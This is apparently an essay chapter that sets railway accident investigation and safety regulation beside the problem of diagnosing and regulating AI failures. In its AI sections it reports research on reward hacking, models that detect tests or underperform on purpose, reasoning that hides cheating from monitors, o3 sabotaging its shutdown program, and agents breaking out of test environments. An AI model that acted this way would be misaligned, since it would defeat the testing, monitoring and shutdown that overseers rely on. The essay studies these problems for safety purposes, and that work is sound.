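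On the morning of 20 October, trains ran without the temporary speed restrictions. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traces the problem to the night before. Just after 11 p.m., the control computer that sends instructions to trains restarted itself, as it did ten or twelve times a year when it encountered a situation its programmers had not foreseen. The restart wiped the restrictions from its memory. A separate server should have sent them back but did not. The signallers let traffic resume because their screen still showed green flags, indicating that the restrictions were in place.

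Three trains crossed the area before anyone reported a problem. The fourth approached a crossing near Barmouth at about 80 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 30. Nobody was hurt, and the driver told the signallers that the display was wrong.

Staff spent most of the day getting the system back to normal. After several failed restarts, an engineer from the supplier, Ansaldo STS, advised the technician on site to delete the server's database and re-enter the restrictions by hand. This worked, but it destroyed the best evidence because nobody had copied the database first. The system also overwrote the server's event log. The two men had no instructions about what to save, and those records had never been useful before.

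RAIB therefore had to rely on a replica, which Hitachi, having taken over Ansaldo STS, built in a laboratory in France. Little of the original design work survived, so Hitachi had to work backwards from its own software to learn how it worked. The server ran several small programs, called threads, at the same time. When the engineers stopped one of them, the replica behaved as the real system had. This thread sent the restrictions to the control computer and told the signallers' screen whether the restrictions had arrived. The designers had counted on the signallers as an independent check, but a single fault could disable both the upload and the check.

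The engineers then looked for what could have stopped the thread and found that it would halt if the same restriction had two different labels in the database.

| Question | RAIB's finding | Strength of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Why did trains receive no restrictions? | A thread on the server had stopped, so it did not reload them | No other failure tried on the replica matched the records |
| Why did the signallers see nothing wrong? | The same thread supplied their screen, which kept showing old data | Reproduced on the replica |
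| What stopped the thread? | A corrupted database | "Probable" |
| What corrupted the database? | A slip by staff, an error in reading or writing data, or a hardware fault, after 27 September | Not established |
| Why did the designers' hazard analysis miss the weakness? | No explanation | Not established |

RAIB uses "probable" to mean highly likely, with a small doubt remaining. It could not exclude a different software fault, electrical interference, or a problem with the power supply or timing. Brown (2021), an RAIB inspector, makes the general point in the presentation *Investigating Software Failures* that finding one explanation that fits the evidence does not rule out others. More explanations will fit when fewer records survive.

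European specifications allowed the equipment that sends speed limits about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or one in about 114,000 years for a single machine running continuously. No trial could demonstrate such a low rate, so the buyer depended on the supplier's development process and on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ansaldo STS had built the server to a lower standard and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. But the company's specifications never required a separate path for the screen's data.

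Much of the safety case came from a high-speed line in France whose design was still unfinished. The French project later moved its temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the weakness there. Nobody made the same change in Wales. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had asked for proof of a full assessment of the French version but accepted a review by the French railway operator instead. Network Rail, which owned the line, also missed the gap, and RAIB thought it probably lacked the experience to examine the specifications closely enough.

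RAIB published its report twenty-six months after the incident, whereas Tyler had signed his reports of 1856 within a fortnight. It made five recommendations:

- Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for its own part in buying and modifying safety-critical software.
- Hitachi should review how it identifies safety requirements and checks that its designs meet them.
- Network Rail should collect and share what it learns from software failures across its engineering disciplines.
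- Network Rail and Hitachi should make sure that staff on the Cambrian lines save useful data before they restore service.
- Hitachi should provide a technical way of keeping the restrictions correct after a restart.

None of these depends on knowing what corrupted the database, or even whether the database was the trigger. RAIB said its design lessons would hold either way. Soon after the incident, and long before the report, control centre staff began entering every restriction by hand after a restart and sending out a test train to check them. This was slow, but it protected people at the crossings whatever the cause had been.

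The permanent changes took longer, and the rail regulator followed them up in letters. ORR (2021) recorded that the recommendation on saving data had been carried out, and Stewart (2024) closed the recommendation on a technical fix. Since May 2022 the control computer has kept the restrictions in memory that survives a restart, so the server no longer has to resend them.

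## Why the failures of AI systems are harder to diagnose

Hitachi's engineers could trace the Cambrian signalling failure to one thread because people had written the program and given each thread a job. A frontier model has no parts with jobs assigned by people, so its developer may be unable to trace a failure to any part or rule, even with a complete record of what the model did.

Engineers did not understand metal fatigue in 1842, but they eventually explained it. The same may happen with AI failures, though several features of AI systems make them harder to explain than axle failures were.

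### No drawing to check against

An engineer can compare a broken axle with its drawing. If the axle is too thin or the iron is bad, the workshop is at fault. If the axle matches the drawing, the design is at fault. Rankine suspected a design fault of this kind in the abrupt steps in axles. In either case, the railway has something to change.

The developer of a model chooses the training text, the practice tasks and the scoring method, and a computer then repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the score. The rules that the model ends up following are a by-product of this process, and nobody designs them in advance. Developers do write documents describing how they want a model to behave, but these, like a railway timetable, specify the intended result without describing the mechanism that produces it.

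A model can fail without anything having broken. Suppose a developer trains a model to write software and scores each program by whether it passes a set of checks. The model may learn to write programs that detect the checks and print the expected answers, which engineers call reward hacking. Because the training rewarded this cheating, an investigator who examines the weights won't find a defect comparable to a crack in an axle.

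### Inputs that nobody can list

A signal box with twenty levers, each in one of two positions, has 2²⁰ possible settings, or about a million. An engineer can work out on paper which ones are dangerous and design the interlocking to prevent them. A ten-word request drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰ possible forms. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but testers can't ignore them, because strange inputs sometimes get past a model's safeguards. An agent also takes in web pages, emails and output from other programs that its developer has never seen.

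The number of possible requests matters less than the lack of a simple pattern in how a model responds to them. August Wöhler could summarise millions of different jolts by how far they bent the axle, because slightly more bending did slightly more damage. A model may respond very differently to two requests that look almost identical to a person, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Most models also generate text partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail when repeated.

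Diagnosing an AI system's failure is slow even when the records are perfect. If an agent deletes a customer's files after reading two hundred pages of correspondence, the cause might be one sentence on page 140, or a combination of sentences that would each have been harmless alone.

### Models that recognise a test

An axle bends the same way on a test bench as under a train, but an AI model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell a test from ordinary use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies, such as a supposedly busy company whose database holds three customers, can reveal the test.

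The best-known measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use is from 2025, so it is already rather old. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. On their scale, 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect separation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

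That study showed that models could recognise tests when somebody asked them to. The evidence on whether they behave differently as a result is more limited. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal activity that seemed to go with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work.

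A model could also do badly on a test on purpose. If a test of knowledge about biological weapons determines how strict the safeguards will be, a model that deliberately underperforms will get weaker safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

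A model that believes it is being tested does not always behave better, so testers cannot correct for this belief by assuming that it makes the results look too good. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may do things it would otherwise have avoided. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests whose instructions described a closed simulation.

### How much a clean test record proves

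Even without this problem, testing can't easily establish that a failure is very rare. Suppose that a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so

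*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* = 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the model fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

In the 1870s, British railways killed one passenger for about every 11.5 million journeys, according to a figure Hansard attributes to Viscount Bury. To show that a model fails no more often than that, a tester would need 3 × 11.5 million, or about 34.5 million, trials without a failure. If one trial failed, the tester would need about 55 million in total.

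Running that many trials is less impractical for AI than it would have been for a railway. If each trial took half an hour, William Farr's estimate of the average train journey, 34.5 million trials would take 17.25 million hours. A developer running 10,000 copies of the model at once could finish in about 72 days, though people or software would still have to check 34.5 million results.

Some safety targets are too strict to test directly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a safety case for the claim that a system has at most a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. Testing that claim directly would take about thirty million years of operation without such an event.

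The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Trials that are too similar are not independent. Suppose the tester reaches 34.5 million trials by running 1,000 scenarios 34,500 times each. If the scenario largely determines whether the model fails, the tester has effectively tested only 1,000 situations, and the upper limit is closer to 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent, than to one in 11.5 million. The railway figure has a similar flaw, because passengers on the same train are exposed to the same accidents.

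Trials are unrepresentative when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *r* of tests, only the other trials provide information about ordinary use, so the upper limit becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)).

| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean trials needed to match one failure in 11.5 million |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5 million |
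| 50 per cent | 69 million |
| 90 per cent | 345 million |
| 99 per cent | 3.45 billion |
| All | No number is enough |

The tester doesn't know which row applies. The model may also be most likely to recognise the tests that matter most, because a scenario that offers it a chance to escape or poison a reservoir looks a lot like a test.

Users also make the trials unrepresentative. Some search for wording that gets a model past its safeguards, whereas railway passengers did not seek out the journeys most likely to wreck the train. When one of these users succeeds and posts the wording online, a failure that occurred once in millions of ordinary requests happens almost every time someone copies it. Honest users change how they use a system too. After an agent has handled their calendar well for a month, they give it their email password, and the calendar trials then have little bearing on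 what it does with that access.

Testing is still useful, because a failure is real whether or not the model recognised the test, and the developer can act on it. A pass is much weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

### The same fault in every copy

Axles made to the same design differ in their metal and wear, so they seldom break on the same day. After one breaks, a railway usually has some time to check the others. Copies of a model have identical weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the rest fail too. If a service handled 100 million requests a day and failed as rarely as the railways killed passengers, it would fail nearly nine times a day. The failures might also happen all at once, for example if a popular website changed its layout and thousands of agents misread it in the same way.

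Railway structures also shared faults, as the Dee Bridge jury feared, but investigators there could test the girders that had not broken. Someone investigating an AI failure has no sound copy to compare with the failed one, because every copy has the same fault.

Models with different weights may share faults too, if their developers train them in similar ways. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists attacks on outside systems in 2026 by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Similar test setups could also explain part of that pattern.

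Shared faults are a particular worry for monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one frontier model to review another's actions and written plans. If the monitor is a copy or close relative of the model it reviews, one blind spot could both cause a failure and hide it. The Cambrian designers made this mistake when they used the same thread to send the speed restrictions and to confirm their delivery to the signallers.

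Identical copies do have an advantage. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can replace a faulty model everywhere within hours, far faster than a railway could replace its girders.

### Written reasoning that leaves things out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A model that is about to cheat on a task may say so there, and a monitor can stop it. But the chain of thought is an output of the model, not a recording of its computation, and it may leave out what mattered.

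Google came across a clear example by accident. It had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its work, but in one small training run the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

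Suppose the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

Google also had an approximate control, a comparable run in which the scoring process could not see the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although the run was small and Google did not use it for any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

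A developer can avoid that mistake. Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, which worries researchers more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) distinguishes two abilities that would make written reasoning less useful: solving problems with no written reasoning at all, and controlling what the reasoning contains, for example by leaving out a topic on instruction.

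The researchers compared how different stages of a model's development affected each ability. Models that initial training had made better at predicting text (those with lower perplexity) could do more without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to a model's internal design had the same effect. Training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what its reasoning contained, and so could reinforcement learning. OpenAI's team calls both measures imperfect, since a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

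This complicates Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal to limit AI progress by setting a limit on how low a model's perplexity can go. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so such a limit might help to keep reasoning readable. But if Jared Kaplan is right that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, models might instead become better at controlling what they write.

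In March 2026 OpenAI published an article titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. That December, however, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported, based on tests of frontier models before release, that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. Recent models could solve much harder problems without visible working, had more control over their written reasoning and more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without visible working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes.

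The same tests are also partly reassuring. Models still had trouble keeping a topic out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI also measured this ability only when researchers had told the model to use it, so it has no figures on how often models do so in ordinary work. The March result may still have been too optimistic. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more control over its reasoning than any current one, and nobody noticed when it came out because the test did not yet exist.

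Training might also reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes experiments on models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, for instance by compressing it or training the model against a monitor. Further training restored much of the lost information. The same method also helped monitors predict the behaviour of undamaged models on three benchmarks. These results are encouraging, but Google's experience should make developers wary of any training that affects the reasoning. A model might learn to write whatever the monitor scores highly, and those scores would not reveal the problem.

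### What interpretability can do now

If a model's written reasoning is unreliable, investigators would like to examine its internal computation. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers within a model represent. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Investigators can easily record activations, but it is very hard to work out what they mean.

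The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2026, translates some of a model's internal numbers, called activations, into words. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output would change if each internal number changed slightly. The researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts, which gives a fixed rule for turning the activations at a layer into a list of likely words. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good lens might show "Texas" in a middle layer, although the model writes only "Austin".

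Some positions in a text give very noisy results, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the method that sorts the activations into groups, makes a separate table for each, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

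The field originally aimed for much more than this. Anthropic's interpretability team set out to understand a model's mechanisms completely, by breaking it into components and describing how they fit together. That would have come close to supplying the design drawing that AI systems lack. On 3 December 2026, the team's Jack Lindsey announced that its priorities had moved to work that could improve safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

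According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the failures of AI systems are harder to diagnose partly because a complete account of a model has proved difficult to produce, although translating internal activity into text is turning out to be workable. Anthropic's latest models can also do much more without writing their reasoning down, so the company needs monitors that read activations directly. It also needs to investigate real incidents, including attacks on outside computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

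Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A lens can show that the idea of a test was active when a model misbehaved, but this does not by itself prove that the idea caused the misbehaviour, just as the bright grains in a broken axle did not prove that the iron had crystallised. Researchers can get better evidence by suppressing the idea and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, although changing activations may disturb other things too.

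### Why some AI inquiries may be easier

The case for optimism about diagnosing AI failures is fairly strong. A model is still intact after an accident, so investigators can rerun an exact copy as often as their budget allows, whereas pieces of the broken Dee bridge girder were lost in the river.

Suppose an agent broke into an outside computer, and investigators rerun the same task 1,000 times and see 20 break-ins. They then remove one permission, run the task another 1,000 times, and see two. If the permission made no difference, the chance that two or fewer of the 22 break-ins in the reruns would fall in the second set is about one in 16,500. Major-General Hutchinson's trial on the hill at Armagh was a similar experiment, but repeating it 1,000 times would have been impractical.

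Rare behaviour can take many reruns to reproduce. An act that occurs once in a hundred runs has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the first hundred reruns. By the 3/*n* rule, investigators need about 300 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. If they have kept these copies, an investigator can also run them to find out roughly when an unwanted behavior first appeared. Peter Lewis had no earlier versions of the Tay Bridge to test, so he had to infer the growth of its cracks from photographs more than a century old.

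Google compared early and late stages of one training run, then compared that run with another, and identified an accidental penalty in the training as the probable cause. It did not have to decode the weights. Like Wöhler's limits for axles, the finding was useful in practice because it showed developers what to stop doing.

Investigators can rerun a model in a sealed environment, but it may detect that it is being tested and behave better or worse than it did during the original incident. They can restore the model but not the websites, people and other agents it was interacting with. Repeating a frontier model's entire training to check a theory would usually cost too much, so researchers use small models, which may not have the same faults.

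Even so, when an AI system's failure depended on a permission or an instruction, an investigator with the right copies could sometimes establish the cause more firmly than Tyler could establish that of a collision.

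## How to write a safety standard when the cause of failure is unknown

A regulator can write a safety standard without being able to explain every failure, but the kind it can write depends on how much it knows about what goes wrong. A design standard requires a particular device or method, so the regulator must know that the device or method works. A performance standard requires a result and leaves the method to the company, so the regulator must know which result protects people and how to check it.

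### The brake clause of 1889

In the brake clause of the Act of 1889, the UK Parliament named a device, the continuous brake, but defined it mostly by what it had to do, such as acting instantly and applying itself if its connection failed. Parliament did not choose between vacuum and compressed air. It also didn't need to know why trains came apart, because a brake of this kind stops both halves whether a coupling has snapped or a clerk has divided the train on a hill.

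Another condition required the brake to be "in regular use in daily working", so a company could not comply by buying good equipment and leaving it disconnected. But the Act gave no stopping distance, although the Royal Commission had wanted every train to be able to stop within 500 yards. An inspector and a company could therefore disagree about what counted as instantaneous.

British regulations from the 1990s are looser still. According to ORR, they make vehicle operators responsible for "suitable and sufficient braking systems". That wording covers any brake engineers invent, but somebody has to judge what is sufficient.

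| Kind of rule | Example | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Required equipment | Interlocking, 1889 | That the equipment prevents a known mistake |
| Required result | A brake that applies itself if the train parts, 1889 | Which result protects people, and how to check it |
| General duty | "Suitable and sufficient" brakes | How to judge each company's answer |
| Size threshold | Steamboats of 150 tons or more, 1852 | A measurable quantity that rises with the danger |
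| Accepted safety case | Railways from 1994 | How to find the weak step in a company's argument |
| Presumption of fault | Burst steamboat boilers, 1838 | Only that the accident happened |

### Was the steamboat law of 1838 too vague?

Critics of early AI bills have used two other laws as warnings, but their accounts of both are partly wrong. They say the American steamboat law of 1838 failed because it was too vague to enforce, and that Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 was too specific to last once lighter vehicles arrived.

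In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Ten weeks later the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months by an inspector, who judged whether they were "sound and fit for use". The Act did not define this phrase or require a pressure test, so two inspectors could honestly disagree about the same boiler.

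The rest of the Act was much more exact. At sea or on the larger lakes, a steamer of up to 200 tons had to carry two lifeboats that could each hold at least twenty people, and a bigger one had to carry three. Both also needed a fire engine and hose. Congress wrote precise rules about drowning and fire, which it understood, and vague ones about explosions, which nobody could explain. The main fault in the lifeboat rule was that it didn't require river steamers to carry any. When the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson in 1852, it had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers.

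Congress did write one exact rule about boilers. Whenever a steamboat stopped, its master had to open the safety valve to keep the pressure down, or face a $200 penalty. The great majority of explosions happened at or near docks, so Congress apparently relied on a pattern in the accidents without an agreed theory of their cause.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that that rule did not address low water in the boilers, since opening a valve released steam without adding water. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level could then fall until the fire was heating bare metal, which weakened the boiler.

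Langlois and his co-authors also estimated how often boilers exploded on the western rivers for the distance that people travelled. Adding up their yearly figures gives these rates:

| Years | Explosions | Billion person-miles | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 0.45 | 38 |
| 1833–37 | 45 | 2.0 | 23 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 12.5 | 2 |

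The rate more than halved after the Act of 1838, but it had already been falling. In their statistical analysis, Langlois and colleagues found no effect from that Act and a large one from its successor of 1852, which required pressure tests and licensed engineers. Pumps that kept running at the dock and better water gauges also helped; both had come into use shortly before the 1852 Act.

*The New Steamboat Law*, written by a supporter of the law in Scientific American, reported that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months, compared with more than 500 deaths in the same months of 1852. Langlois's rates imply that deaths from explosions on the western rivers fell from about 238 in 1852 to about 10 in 1853, but rose to about 114 in 1854. The law probably saved lives, but it was less effective than it looked in its first year.

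Specificity was only part of why the law of 1852 succeeded. The U.S. Congress still told inspectors to look for "suitable and safe provisions" against fire, and one of the more specific measures, the Treasury's introduction of a patented device called the Evans safety guard, went badly. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the engineers' resistance to the device as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service. General wording can work if competent inspectors apply it consistently, but in 1838 Congress had left inspection to whomever the local judge appointed.

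### The Red Flag Act

Under the Act of 1865, steam vehicles on British roads could travel at no more than four miles an hour, or two in towns. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of traction engines that weighed up to fourteen tons and frightened horses. The law treated even a one-ton motor car as one of these engines until Parliament relaxed the rules for light vehicles in 1896.

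The law was less rigid than the usual story suggests. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 and reduced the distance to twenty yards, though somebody still had to walk in front. It is also hard to know whether the Act deprived Britain of an early lead in cars, as critics have claimed. Petrol cars appeared in Germany only in the mid-1880s, so for about twenty years the Act could hold back only steam vehicles.

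The criticism still applies to the last ten years. The danger came mostly from weight, speed and frightened horses, but Parliament had written its rules for a type of machine. Speed limits based on a vehicle's weight and stopping distance could have let light cars go faster without a new Act.

### Tracks and switches

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that governments should regulate the effects of AI, not the technology itself. "We didn't regulate the railroad tracks and switches", he writes, but the effects of using them, such as rates and worker safety.

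This is historically wrong. The Act of 1889 let the Board of Trade order companies to interlock their points (called "switches" in America) with their signals. Its officers had been inspecting the track of new lines since the 1840s. Wheeler's example of worker safety also counts against him, because Congress protected brakemen by requiring automatic couplers. The US government has set standards for track since 1971.

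Wheeler is right about rates, and the brake clause lasted a long time, which supports his preference for rules about results. But a rule that only forbids a bad result gives a company little guidance when nobody knows what causes it. For example, a steamboat owner could not have learned from a law against boiler explosions that he should buy a different pump.

### Signals that fail to danger

Engineers have several ways of limiting failures they can't explain or predict. One is to design equipment so that it ends up in a safe state when it fails. The Great Northern Railway's signals were supposed to do this. A signalman pulled a wire to lower the arm to clear, and a counterweight raised it to danger if he let the wire go slack or the wire broke.

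On 21 January 1876, in a severe snowstorm, ice and snow made the signal arms and wires too heavy for the counterweights to lift. The company normally left its signals at clear, so they stuck there. When signalmen moved their levers to danger, the signals kept showing a white light, which then meant clear.

A signalman at Holme tried to stop a late coal train so that an express from Scotland could pass it. The coal train kept going, and he reported that it had run past his signals. The express driver also saw only white lights, and hit the coal train at Abbots Ripton as it was backing into a siding. A second express then ran into the wreckage from the other direction. The collisions killed 13 people and injured around 60 (Pullin 2026, *Abbots Ripton*). The line used the block system, which depended on signals that drivers could trust.

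The inquiry recommended that companies keep signals at danger by default, so that a signal stuck in that position would stop trains. Nobody would have to predict whether ice, rust or a broken pulley would jam it. The inquiry also wanted signalmen to know what their signals were really showing.

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is permission that expires. The agent can act only while a separate monitor keeps renewing its access, perhaps every ten seconds, so a crash or a lost connection stops the agent. This works whatever caused the interruption, but it doesn't stop an agent that is running normally and doing the wrong thing.

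Stopping can also be dangerous. In Clayton Tunnel, the second driver obeyed a red flag and stopped in the path of the third train. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors without a usable copy. The developer therefore has to work out a safe stopping point for each kind of task, which is difficult for a system that people can use for almost anything.

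### Separation and safety margins

The block system keeps a train out of an occupied section of track, whatever the reason the train ahead has stopped. A developer can similarly isolate an AI agent by running it in a sealed environment or giving it only one customer's files. But an agent may find a way around the barrier, which a train on rails can't do. In 2026, several AI agents reached outside computers from their test environments. Even an intact barrier doesn't protect against harmful output that people are allowed to take through it, such as a program that the agent wrote and staff run elsewhere.

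Engineers also used safety margins long before they understood metal fatigue. The Board's sixfold margin for moving loads on cast-iron girders, for example, left room for flaws that nobody had found. Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar allowance for AI. A developer would assess a model as if it had already gained a year's improvement from better prompts and software tools, and had been trained further with about a tenth of the original computation. Once real improvements had used up this allowance, the developer would have to reassess the model.

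A safety margin is harder to set for an AI model than for a girder. A girder that holds sixty tons will normally hold ten. But a model that scores 30 per cent on a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily half as dangerous as one that scores 60, and nobody knows the score at which real attacks begin to succeed. A margin based on such scores is better than none, but its size is largely a guess.

### Staged use and independent shutdown

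With staged use, a regulator can rely less on guesses and more on experience. The Ballynahinch line could open with one engine in steam, and a developer can offer an agent to a few customers before it offers it to everyone. The 3/*n* rule gives some idea of how fast to expand. If an agent has done *n* tasks without a failure and the next stage has *m* tasks, the upper limit on the expected number of failures in that stage is about

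*m* × 3/*n* = 3*m*/*n*

If the regulator allows another 10,000 tasks after the first 1,000, it accepts the possibility of about 30 failures. If it goes straight to a million, that rises to about 3,000. The regulator has to know how bad a failure could be, even if it doesn't know what the failures will be, because it could tolerate 30 misfiled emails but not 30 attacks on other people's computers.

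The calculation is no longer valid if customers start giving the agent harder tasks, or if the agent behaves differently with more access. Staged use also works only if the developer can go back a stage, so it offers little protection once the weights are public.

Independent shutdown means being able to stop a system without its cooperation. The brake clause provided for this by allowing both the guards and the driver to apply the brake. A similar rule for AI agents could require a control that both staff and an automatic monitor can use to stop every copy of the agent. It could also require the developer to use the control in ordinary work, because one that nobody has tried for a year may not work.

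The control also has to be something the agent can't tamper with. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that during a test OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes sabotaged the program meant to switch it off. A monitor that misses the same problems as the agent is not fully independent of it. Even a switch that always works can't take back messages already sent or stop a copy running on someone else's computer.

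### Railway safety cases from 1994

A regulator has to decide whether a company's combination of protections is enough. It can ask the company to explain why it is enough in a safety case, like the one for the Cambrian signalling. Buhl and colleagues trace the idea to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that companies followed design rules without thinking about the safety of the whole system.

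When the government privatised Britain's railways, they adopted safety cases. Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, a company could not run trains until somebody else had accepted its safety case. Johnson's *Safety Cases* lists four parts of a safety case: a safety policy with objectives, a risk assessment, the company's systems for managing safety, and its measures for controlling the risks.

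The company then had to follow the procedures it had described, and could face prosecution if it did not. It had a defence if following them would have been unsafe in the circumstances and there was no time to revise the document. It generally needed acceptance before making a material change. It also had to review the whole case at least every three years, which would be far too slow for AI.

The weak point was the choice of reviewer. The Health and Safety Executive, a government agency, accepted the track company's safety case. The track company then accepted the train operators' safety cases, even though they were its paying customers. It only had to be satisfied that the operators' procedures would let it meet its own safety duties.

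New regulations in 2000 introduced assessment by a body other than the track company. Since October 2006, *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* have required train operators on the main line to maintain a safety management system and hold a safety certificate. An AI law would repeat the mistake of 1994 if it let cloud companies approve the safety cases of developers who rent computers from them.

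### A safety case for an AI agent

In the version that Buhl and colleagues propose for frontier AI, the reviewer assumes that a system is unsafe until the developer's argument shows otherwise. The developer must also state the conditions under which the argument holds. Signatories to the European code of practice already have to do something similar. They must justify why a model's risks are acceptable, describe their safety margins and say what would invalidate the justification, but they don't need anyone to accept the justification before release.

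Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI better than detailed rules, because experts can't yet say which precautions are enough. Developers also know more than regulators, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to read each case closely. To learn how to judge safety cases, the regulator could begin by collecting them without the power to reject them.

Safety cases have considerable drawbacks. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a reviewer was too lenient with a long and partly secret argument than to check whether a company has exceeded a numerical limit. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most people who use them think they do.

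Suppose that a developer wants to release an agent for office work. Its safety case might include this argument:

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In customers' use, the agent breaks into an outside computer in fewer than one task in 100,000 | Steps 1 to 3 |
| Step 1 | The agent did 300,000 test tasks without a break-in | Complete logs, which an outside team has searched |
| Step 2 | A clean record over 300,000 independent tasks puts the rate below 3/300,000, or one in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence | Arithmetic |
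| Step 3 | The test tasks are like customers' tasks, and the agent behaves the same way in both | A comparison of the tests with a sample of real work |

Step 3 fails if the agent can recognise a test. The comparison shows that the two sets of tasks look alike to the people who checked them, but the agent may be able to tell them apart. If it recognised 90 per cent of the tests and always behaved well in those, only 30,000 tasks would count, and the upper limit would rise to one in 10,000. The logs and the arithmetic would still be correct, so someone who read only the claim and the test results could easily miss the problem. Step 3 is therefore worth writing out even when the evidence for it is poor.

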